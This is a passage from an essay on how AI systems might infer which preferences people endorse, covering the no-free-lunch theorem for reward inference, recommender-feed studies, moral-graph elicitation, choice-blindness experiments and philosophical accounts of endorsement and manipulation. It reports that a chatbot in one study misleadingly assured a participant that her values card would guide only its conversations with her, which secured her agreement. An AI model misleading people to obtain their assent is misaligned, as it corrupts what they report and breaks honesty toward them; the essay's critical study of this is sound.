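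Oddly, the definition also counts failing to make someone perfectly rational as an override, which Armstrong and Mindermann accept. Suppose that even with the switch off she wants to read, but she plans poorly and reads on only half of her evenings. Her average reward is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the system could use the switch to make her read every evening, she would get 1, so leaving her alone has a regret of 0.4. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their notation doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. They also show that a system unsure which pair is right may expect more reward from turning the switch on.

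### Adding a second layer

The notation so far doesn't represent endorsement. A designer could add a second function, *E*, that gives each of the person's wants a positive number if she endorses it, a negative number if she disowns it, and zero if she has no attitude to it. The planner then takes both functions and returns a policy, p(R, E) = π, which covers what she says as well as what she does.

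The same proof shows that for any policy π, there is a planner that returns π whatever R and E are. This is a direct extension of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, though they neither state nor discuss the extension. Their flipped pair also extends. If p(R, E) = π, define a new planner p′(R, E) = p(R, −E), which treats every approval as disapproval and the reverse. Then p′(R, −E) = p(R, E) = π, so the same behaviour fits the opposite approvals with R unchanged. Even an observer who knew exactly how much a person wanted everything could not deduce from her behaviour which of those wants she endorsed.

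Ordinary planners can also produce this problem, although it looks like a trick when the planners are abstract. Suppose Nadia eats ice cream from the tub around midnight, five nights a week, and texts her sister each following morning that she wishes she could stop. At least three models predict both the eating and the texts.

In the first account, she wants the ice cream but wishes she didn't. Her resolve fails when she is tired, and the texts are sincere.

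In the second account, she pretends to feel guilty. She enjoys the ice cream and has no objection to enjoying it, but her sister is always on a diet, and the two of them stay close by complaining about their own weakness.

In the third account, she has no second-order attitude. At midnight she wants ice cream, and in the morning she wants her stomach to stop hurting. "I wish I could stop" is just what she says when she feels sick, much as people with hangovers say they will never drink again. She has never asked herself whether she ought to have the craving.

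An assistant that does her shopping would need to know which model is right. If she wishes she didn't have the craving, she might be grateful if the assistant stopped buying ice cream. If she is only acting guilty, she would be annoyed. If she only wants to avoid the stomach ache, she might like a smaller tub or a lactose-free brand.

Some of these models would need extra assumptions to fit new evidence. If Nadia bought a lock for the freezer and told nobody, the second model would fit only with an added assumption, perhaps that she also likes to think of herself as someone who struggles. Most people would find this far-fetched and reject the model, and they would probably be right. But they would be relying on a view of which motives people usually have, which they couldn't get from Nadia's behaviour alone.

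The second layer also clarifies Frankfurt's remark that the unwilling addict can say that the force moving him is not his own. In this notation, the addict is asking an observer to move the craving from R, where it counts as something he wants, to p, where it counts as one of his malfunctions. The willing addict would leave it in R, but both arrangements predict the same injections.

### The assumptions people already make

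People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong. They often agree, and their judgements often help to predict what people will do. The blog post *normative assumptions regret* points out that almost everyone considers anchoring a bias rather than a human value. If the problem were as hopeless as the theorem suggests, it would be hard to see how people could make such judgements so successfully.

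Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to humans too, so people must rely on shared assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they are about what counts as a real want or a mistake. *normative assumptions regret* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between planner-reward pairs with the same policy. No observation bears on such an assumption, so it can't be true or false in the ordinary way. People can only ask whether it defines human wants in a way they find acceptable. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong (2019) goes further and argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that observers choose to adopt, not a fact about the world.

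Widespread agreement would be enough for many practical purposes, whatever its source, but people agree most readily about biases like anchoring, which nobody wants to defend. An assistant would need help mainly with cases where people agree much less, such as whether someone who eats ice cream at midnight is enjoying her life or failing to control herself.

The post tests one candidate assumption, that feelings and expressions of regret, in the everyday sense, carry true information about what people want. In its example, someone is equally likely to receive a sword or an iPhone as a gift. They say "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the iPhone. Without the assumption, the recipient could prefer either gift and might simply like saying those words on those occasions. The assumption implies that they prefer the sword, but strangely,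 it doesn't rule out an anti-rational planner. The recipient might want the sword, also want to lie about it, and fail so completely at lying that they always tell the truth.

If we assume that expressions of regret are sincere, more evidence would help, because Occam's razor becomes useful again. If the recipient repeatedly tried to get the sword and then said they were pleased with it, the simplest remaining explanation would be that they were rational. But expressions of regret aren't always sincere, just as people thank formal relatives for presents they dislike. A system would need to know when the assumption holds, and fully describing those occasions could be almost as complicated as the original problem. The post suggests asking people whether their own or someone else's regret was likely to be genuine in a given situation, but this also assumes that their answers are correct.

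In Nadia's case, trusting expressed regret would rule out the second model, in which she pretends to feel guilty. But an observer still couldn't tell whether she rejects the craving or only dislikes the stomach ache, because she could regret eating the ice cream without regretting that she wants it. To learn what she endorses, the observer would also need an assumption about second-order attitudes.

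Some researchers openly state the normative assumption behind their systems. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used a survey in which 1,376 people in a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six energy policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices in writing. Choices and explanations can conflict, as when someone supports a policy associated with sustainability but writes only about saving money. In such cases, three of the five methods that Liscio and colleagues compared gave priority to the explanations, based on the philosophical view that if someone chooses by deliberating about their values, those values should appear in the reasons they give.

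Taking the conflicts into account brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators, which is evidence that the rule matches how people interpret each other. The closer match can't show that the explanations revealed what the participants really valued, because the evaluators also had to make normative assumptions. The rule also seems better suited to choices about energy policy than to eating ice cream at midnight, which few people decide to do by deliberating about their values.

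### Looking inside the decision

The theorem concerns behaviour, so it may not apply to information about how a person reaches a decision. Two people with the same policy may reach decisions through different mental processes, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a hand of poker.

A player holds two kings. The cards on the table are a third king, two tens, a queen and a seven, which gives her a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, and a random hand would contain both about once in 990 deals. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Although she could fold, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

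A poker player calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, in which case she called because she judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she called because she judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. Both reward functions explain her choice, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

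If she were a computer program, the code might show which explanation is right. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below one half. Anyone who read the code could tell which player wanted the money.

They could do so only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning. The symbol-grounding problem is the problem of linking the symbols inside a system to the things they stand for. A programmer could have swapped the labels, and a brain has no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people could usually find out what a human player wanted by watching other hands, such as one in which she knew Bob's cards. But they think anyone who interprets those hands is already making many normative assumptions.

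These assumptions might be quite modest. The post *normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that searches an agent's code for two components, one that scores histories and one that uses the scores to choose actions. If the program finds them and can confirm that they control the agent's behaviour, it reports the scores as the agent's reward function, which may be far more complicated than the program itself. However, according to the post, the program would find nothing in a human brain and would report a reward of zero for everything. A version for humans would need to contain much more information about how people think, though perhaps less than a full list of what they want.

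This seems the most promising way to tell Nadia's three models apart, since they differ in what goes on in her head. But endorsement would be even harder to ground than the chance of winning. Suppose a brain scan detected a representation of disapproval whenever she opened the freezer. The disapproval might be her own, or she might be imagining what her sister would say. People represent other people's opinions as well as their own, so an observer would need a way to tell which opinions were hers.

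### Learning the mistakes from data

Another approach is to learn people's biases along with their preferences. Evans and colleagues did this in their doughnut-shop model for a few biases they had chosen in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner with a neural network. They knew that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem made this impossible without assumptions, so they looked for weak ones. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

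Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in small mazes. Some agents were optimal, and others were shortsighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. They scored each method by how much reward it earned when planning with the rewards it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over all the agents, learning the planner from tasks with known rewards scored 89.5%, assuming that every agent was noisily rational scored 79.7%, and assuming perfect rationality scored 67%. But neural networks plan imprecisely. When the agent was optimal, an exact model scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the learned planner. They concluded that the inaccuracy of the networks outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

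One of their comparisons illustrates the theorem. For the optimal agent, they trained a planner and rewards together, beginning with a planner that already behaved almost optimally. The inferred rewards earned 88.5% of the maximum, compared with 2.6% without that starting point. Yet the second version predicted the agent better, getting 72% of its moves right in mazes with rearranged walls, while the first got 64%. Choosing between them by predictive accuracy alone would have meant picking the nearly useless account of what the agent wanted.

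*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner. It trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards behind it. The paper proves that, with enough data, the method does as well as the behaviour allows, however clumsy the behaviour is, provided that the people it later serves behave in the same way as the people in the examples. The method also requires someone to know the true rewards, as an experimenter does when setting the goal of a robotics task. To learn endorsement this way, a designer would need examples from many people like Nadia, with each craving correctly labelled as endorsed or not. The only obvious sources for those labels are what the people say about themselves and what others think of them.

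Researchers now study AI systems' choices with similar methods. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers an agent's preferences from its moves in games. It assumes a fixed form for the agent's utility function and a model of how the agent's partner will respond. It notes that, even with the same preferences, an action can receive different values under different assumptions about planning or the partner.

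People may also behave inconsistently because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches someone learn, such as a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees the viewer's choices but not how much she enjoys each film. What the observer can infer depends on how the viewer learns.

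First, they assume only that she gradually stops making serious mistakes, so that her average regret falls towards zero. The observer can then guess that her favourite is whatever she chose last. Acting on these guesses loses at most one more unit of reward in total than she loses while learning. But the observer can't work out how much she likes anything else. If she watches the same thriller every night from the start, she may love it and hate all other films, or she may like every film equally. In both cases she has made no mistakes.

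Alternatively, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that she is noisily rational and that her estimates of her own enjoyment approach the truth over time. Now the films she picks less often are informative, because the formula for noisy choice converts how often she picks each film into how much she likes it. They prove that an observer who knows how noisy her choices are can recover all of her rewards with an error that shrinks on average. They acknowledge that real people's limitations don't fit this model well.

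Both versions assume that her true rewards are fixed from the start. Under this assumption, a viewer who starts with comedies and ends with thrillers has discovered a taste she always had. But a recommender that showed her thrillers until she came to like them could have left the same viewing history.

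## Is it enough to ask people which preferences they endorse?

People have evidence about themselves that no observer has. Nadia knows whether she was thinking about her stomach when she texted her sister, and whether she has ever stood at the freezer arguing with herself. Someone who wishes they liked mushrooms can say so, although their shopping doesn't reveal it. Asking can also uncover approval, which behaviour rarely shows. The film viewer, for example, could say whether she is glad she likes thrillers.

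Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their statements, partly because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. But studies of online feeds suggest that statements contain useful information that clicks do not.

### What people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two versions of a news recommender. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles and asked about each article, "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They describe an ideal preference as one a person wants to hold, which is close to a second-order preference. They then trained models to predict both answers for ten of the articles from how likely people said they were to read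 or save the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts. Each then received a recommendation for either the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the "actual" and "ideal" models picked different articles. All rows except the first and last show average ratings on a seven-point scale.

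| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
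| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People who got the "ideal" recommendation enjoyed it somewhat less but felt better off for it. However, nearly all the benefits were self-reported, like the preferences themselves. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance will probably also say that it left them better off, whether or not they save any money. The only outcome that involved a real decision was whether to read the article, and it favoured the "actual" model. Khambatta and colleagues also picked the ten articles because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences, so the two models' recommendations might differ less often in an ordinary feed.

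The word "ideally" is ambiguous too. A participant might take it to mean what they would read with a free afternoon, or what a well-informed citizen would read. They could give the finance article a high ideal rating without objecting to their love of scandal.

### What people want in their feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 whether they wanted to be shown tweets like those in two sets. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the person, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered the question for each tweet.

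In Twitter's own experiments, engagement ranking had led people to spend more time on the platform. But the participants wanted the tweets it selected only slightly more than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). The selected tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards their authors' political opponents (by 0.24).

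Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by each person's answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers would therefore have seen fewer opposing views. A real platform has far more tweets to choose from, and people might welcome civil tweets from opponents if there were any. Still, people can endorse a preference that is bad for public debate, such as wanting to hear only from their own side.

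Some kinds of behaviour match people's stated values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in posts. On average, a person's stated values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the ranking promoted. People's likes and reposts also matched their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on party and type of engagement. Replies did not (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. The engagement data came from only 149 people, and replies made up just 6.8% of it, so the result for replies is tentative.

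A recommender that learned from follows and reposts might therefore stay closer to what people say they value than one that learned from replies. But other people can see follows and reposts, so the wish to look good might explain part of the agreement between those actions and what people say they value.

### Asking whether a change makes someone wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed moral-graph elicitation, a process that asks people to judge changes in values. They tried it with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, or a parent's about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework.

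A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If the participant gave a slogan, it asked about real decisions they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then wrote a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. The participant could ask for changes to the card.

GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one card's value to another's. Participants read three of these and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in some context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs to choose by B there. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B against other values. In one story, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that the aim was a sense of achievement, and that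 curiosity is a better way to reach it.

If most participants agreed that a change made the person wiser, it became an arrow in the moral graph. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them, to find the best-supported values in each context. PageRank counts indirect support, so if some people judge A wiser than B and others judge C wiser than A, both judgements raise C's rank.

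Calling such a change wise comes close to expressing a preference-change preference, though participants were judging a fictional person's change rather than their own. The paper describes its main agreement figure, 89%, in two ways. In the results section, participants saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their own was in a fair position. In an appendix, 89% of those whose value lost are said to have endorsed the winning value over their own. These claims differ because a participant could accept the result as fair and still think their own value was wiser. The first description is safer to rely on, since the appendix cites the results section for the figure.

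Neither version shows that participants would have reached the same judgements without the stories. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally convincing stories about the opposite changes and checking whether people still favour the original ones.

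An interview printed in the paper also shows how agreement can come about. A Christian participant who opposed abortion received a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card would guide only its interactions with her, which was misleading because the exercise was meant to build a shared graph. When it asked again whether the card was accurate, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

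In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) build on this work and extend it to companies, markets and governments. They argue that a preference ranking cannot distinguish a value from an addiction or a fad. They think adding preferences over preferences doesn't solve the problem, because designers still need outside judgements about which preferences to trust. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value. A model might admit only what a person considers part of living well, or require a new value to correct or balance an old one. Their main worked example is moral-graph elicitation. They describe the 89% in a third way, as the share who agreed that both the process and the output were fair.

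This structure gives people a more definite question to answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is their own. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations, it becomes hard to distinguish preferences people would have reported unprompted from suggestions they accept. They make this point about systems that store values as ordinary text, but it applies equally to a card that a chatbot has drafted. They also say that distinguishing genuine moral help from subtle manipulation is an open problem.

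### Answers that depend on the question

Even without a chatbot's suggestions, an answer can depend on how someone asks the question. Many people could honestly say yes to both "Do you wish you watched fewer thrillers?" and "Are you happy with your taste in films?", although the first implies that something is wrong with thrillers and the second implies that nothing is. Nadia may also be more likely to disapprove of her craving for ice cream if she has just answered several questions about her health.

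Researchers often randomise the order of their questions, as Khambatta and colleagues did within each group. This keeps order effects from favouring one condition over another, but each participant still answers in one order, so an assistant that serves one person can't average out the effect.

People also want to look good, and wanting financial advice is more respectable than wanting gossip about a paternity case. An anonymous survey removes only part of the pressure to give the respectable answer, because people want to think well of themselves too. Nadia might give an anonymous researcher the same guilty answer she gives her sister.

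People may also form a preference while answering the question. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites evidence that people like an option more after choosing it and like the rejected one less. A person who has never considered whether they endorse a taste might pick an answer almost at random, then come to believe it.

### Defending answers they never gave

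In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness". Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

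Most people don't care much which of two strangers' faces they prefer, so the researchers moved on to moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some statements were general principles, and others concerned current controversies such as prostitution and the treatment of illegal immigrants. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements. A person who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

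The experimenter asked participants to read some statements aloud, repeated the apparent opinion back to them and asked them to explain it. For 47% of the reversals, participants either corrected the opinion or said afterwards that it had seemed wrong, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Independent raters, who did not know the original answers, read transcripts of the explanations and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

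*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment, run shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. Participants stated how they intended to vote and answered 12 questions on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly swapped the form for one with an average of 6.8 answers moved to the other side. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers to show which coalition the form favoured, and 92% of participants accepted a total that contradicted their original position.

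When asked again how they would vote, participants given a false result had moved their answers an average of 15.9 millimetres towards it on a 100-millimetre scale, while a control group had moved 1.7 millimetres towards their true result. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 35% changed category: 10% switched sides, 19% became undecided and 6% stopped being undecided. The experiment did not record how participants voted in the election.

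In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report that people's political attitudes changed lastingly after they received false feedback about their own answers. Strandberg, in *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020), identifies confabulation, here inventing reasons for an answer one never gave, as an important part of the process. Asking people to explain what they endorse could therefore strengthen a mistaken answer. An AI system with a faulty record of what a user said might have the same effect, even if no one meant to deceive the user.

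The moral-graph interviews also let people accept someone else's answer. If a participant's card closely resembled an earlier one, the system showed them the earlier card and asked how well it represented them. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt well represented by their final card. Most of the matches may have been good, but the choice-blindness experiments suggest that some people would also have accepted a bad one. Mixing in a few deliberately wrong cards would show how many people accept them.

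### Are only weak attitudes affected?

One objection is that the trick works on opinions people barely hold, and some evidence supports this. In the moral survey, people were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given an extreme rating. In the election study, people whose voting intention stayed the same had been more certain of it at the start, and about half of those the trick did not influence mentioned their political identity or past votes. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a later study in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

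People may also keep their original preference even when they fail to object to a false version of it. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports an experiment in which most participants could still give a rating consistent with their original one after seeing a false version. Those who had missed the change did this just as well as those who had caught it.

But participants in the moral survey missed 31% of reversals even when they had chosen the very end of the scale. Extreme answers also moved further when reversed, for example from 1 to 9, which may have made those changes easier to spot. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to catch a reversal, and neither were voters who rated themselves politically certain or engaged.

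These experiments tested opinions about faces, morals and policies, not endorsement. If weak attitudes are the most vulnerable, many endorsements may be even more vulnerable than those opinions, because people rarely ask themselves whether they approve of wanting something. A viewer may have strong opinions about a thriller without having any opinion about her taste for thrillers. But if a smoker has spent ten years trying to quit, a false record of her answers would probably not persuade her that she approves of wanting cigarettes.

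### Better questions

A good question separates a want from its consequences. An assistant could ask Nadia whether she would still want to lose her craving if ice cream never upset her stomach. A yes would be some evidence that she disowns the craving itself. The assistant should also let her answer that she has never thought about it, since otherwise it may record an attitude that the question created.

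The assistant would do better to let her answer in her own words before suggesting anything, and to confirm her answer before asking for reasons. It could then ask again on another day with the wording reversed. Consistent answers would be more credible, though she might just remember what she said last time. She could also give inconsistent answers honestly. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) links inconsistency to uncertainty, citing experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

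The Argentine results suggest asking Nadia how sure she is of this particular answer rather than how strong her convictions are in general. She should get to answer at midnight as well as in the morning, because asking only in the morning assumes that her calmer self is the one to believe. It would also help if whoever asks has nothing to gain from either answer, unlike a shop that sells ice cream or an app that sells diets.

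Her answers would be stronger evidence if she had also acted on them at her own expense, such as by secretly buying a lock for the freezer. If a smoker gives the same answer to both wordings, on good days and bad, and has tried twice to quit, they very probably do want to be rid of the craving. But the film viewer might say just as consistently and sincerely that she is glad to love thrillers, even if a recommender had deliberately given her the taste.

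## Can a manipulated person sincerely endorse what they were made to want?

The film viewer is sincere when she says she is glad to love thrillers. She has thought about the taste and approves of it. Philosophers disagree about whether her approval makes the taste her own if someone else produced both. On structural accounts, endorsement depends only on a person's present attitudes, while on historical accounts it also depends on how those attitudes arose. Most of the arguments come from work on free will and moral responsibility. Frankfurt's account is structural, and two early objections to it did not concern manipulation.

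### What gives a second-order desire its authority?

On Frankfurt's account, a smoker sides against her craving if she wishes to be rid of it. But she may not endorse that wish either. Perhaps she picked it up from a health campaign and half resents it. If she can endorse a desire only by having a higher-order desire about it, which she must also endorse, the series never ends.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised an objection that applies even if the series is short. He asked whether someone could be a wanton about their own second-order desires. An addict might want his craving to prevail and also want his wish to stop to prevail, without caring which of these second-order desires wins. Adding second-order desires has then only increased the number of competing desires. Watson saw no reason why a desire should represent the person merely because it is about another desire.

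Frankfurt first replied that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment matters rather than higher-order desire. If commitment is what matters, a smoker can commit herself to not smoking without first taking a view of her desires.

Frankfurt later compared the commitment to checking a sum. In the lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) explains that someone who has added up a column several times can reasonably decide that no further check is needed, so stopping there isn't arbitrary. Holton doubts that the comparison fits a real conflict, in which a person embraces one desire and treats the other as an outlaw. Such decisions may also be inconsistent. A person might side with her work over her family, her family over her health, and her health over her work.

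Frankfurt then changed his account again to rely on a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. This stops the regress because satisfaction is the absence of any urge to change, not a further desire that needs approval. But it also lowers the standard. In lectures published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005), he counts a person as having made a desire her own even if she accepts it "in weary resignation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes an addict who has given up the struggle and drearily accepts his craving. Few people would say that he approves of having the craving and acting on it. Holton likewise reads Frankfurt's later notion as acceptance, which a person can give without approving.

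### Valuing instead of wanting

Watson proposed looking for a different kind of attitude rather than a higher desire. He imagined a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no good at all in the injury, not even a slight good outweighed by other things. Watson held that to value something is to judge it good, and that such judgements can move people to act just as appetites can.

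He therefore divided a person into two overlapping systems. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her beliefs, lead her to judge what is best to do. The motivational system consists of whatever moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that the two agree. The unwilling addict's craving moves him to take the drug even though he sees no value in taking it, or too little to justify it.

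On this view, people usually ask what is worth doing before they form second-order desires about which of their desires should prevail. A smoker who judges that quitting is worth the trouble will therefore also want her desire to quit to prevail.

The proposal also helps us avoid mistaking a habit of feeling for considered disapproval, an error that is easy to make with Frankfurt's model. Watson describes people who learned as children that divorce is wicked. As adults they may feel guilty at the thought of divorce even though they see nothing to justify staying married. Their guilt is only a habit, though it resembles considered disapproval of the wish to leave. If Nadia feels disapproval when she opens the freezer, it might be of the same kind.

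J. David Velleman later raised Watson's question against Watson's own view, asking why a person's value judgements should represent her standpoint any more than her second-order desires do. Watson's partial answer was that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. She can't reject them all at once, because she would have no standpoint from which to do it. This is a good reason to give the whole set some authority, but it also means that if someone replaced the whole set overnight, she would have none of her old values left from which to object.

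### Ann and Beth

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a case in which a hypnotist implants a second-order desire and the subject brings her other desires into line with it. If a third-order desire is supposed to certify the second-order one, the hypnotist can implant that too, and so on for each higher order.

The philosopher Alfred Mele gave the best-known version in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who spends nearly all her time on her work and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth (not the walker who avoids the doughnut shop) values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. Persuasion fails, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values and erase whatever competes with it. Beth wakes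 up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, approves of her new life completely.

The argument against structural accounts goes like this:

1. Ann endorses her devotion to philosophy.
2. After the brainwashing, Beth has the same present attitudes to philosophy as Ann, including the same attitudes to her own wants.
3. If endorsement depends only on present attitudes, Beth endorses her devotion as fully as Ann does.
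4. But Beth's devotion is not her own in the way that Ann's is.
5. So endorsement, if it is to show which wants are a person's own, can't depend only on present attitudes.

Watson's account does no better than Frankfurt's here, because the brainwashers changed Beth's judgements of what is good along with her desires.

A defender might attack the second step by arguing that Beth remembers caring about other things and should find the change strange. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) discusses a later case of Mele's that addresses this objection. Scientists secretly give Paul, a selfish father, the values of Pat, a devoted one. In the morning Paul is surprised to care so much about his daughter and so little about the new car he wanted. He concludes that he must have grown tired of his selfish ways, wholeheartedly embraces his new values, and takes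 out a large loan for her college fees. His surprise leads him to a false explanation, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended opinions they had never given.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the fourth step, which rests on intuition. Many readers share that intuition, but they might be reacting partly to the dean's conduct, which is outrageous whatever one thinks of Beth's new life.

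### From brainwashing to an ordinary life

In his four-case argument, published in 2001, Derk Pereboom tries to extend the intuition to everyone. In each case, a man commits murder while meeting structural theories' conditions for responsibility.

In the first of Pereboom's four cases, scientists make a man kill by controlling his brain electronically from moment to moment. In the second, they program him long in advance, and he lives a seemingly normal life until the program leads him to kill. In the third, the people around him indoctrinate him throughout his childhood and youth. In the fourth, he grows up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens. Pereboom argues that the man isn't responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next changes this, so he isn't responsible in the fourth either.

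Pereboom is arguing against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine all they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compatibilists can either insist that the man is responsible even in the first case or look for a relevant difference somewhere along the series. The second reply is easier to believe, because small differences can add up. Children and adults differ, for example, even though few people could name the day on which a child becomes an adult.

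The same four cases can be applied to endorsement, where determinism matters less. If the man approves of his own ruthlessness in all four, defenders of a historical account have to explain why indoctrination undermines his approval but a normal upbringing does not, even though he chose neither.

### The reply that origins don't matter

Frankfurt rejected the fourth step of the argument about Beth, at least for freedom and responsibility. In a 2002 reply quoted in the encyclopedia, he accepts that a manipulator may give someone an entirely new character, and holds that the person is then responsible for the choices that follow from it. He argues that everyone is shaped by circumstances beyond their control, and that it makes no difference whether these are natural forces or another person's designs. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes a further requirement from the same reply,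 that the attitudes must be reasonably well integrated with the rest of the person's mind. Beth's new values meet this requirement, although a single alien urge would not.

This is less callous than it sounds, because Frankfurt can still blame the dean as severely as anyone. He had already noted in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* that a person may be responsible for a free act while someone else is also responsible for their having done it. Frankfurt also gives a reason for looking at the present. He argues that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them now, whatever produced them, whereas Aristotle thought people were responsible for their characters because they had helped to form them. Otherwise, if a person grew up among cruel people and now works hard at being kind, we would have to judge her childhood before we could count her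 kindness as hers.

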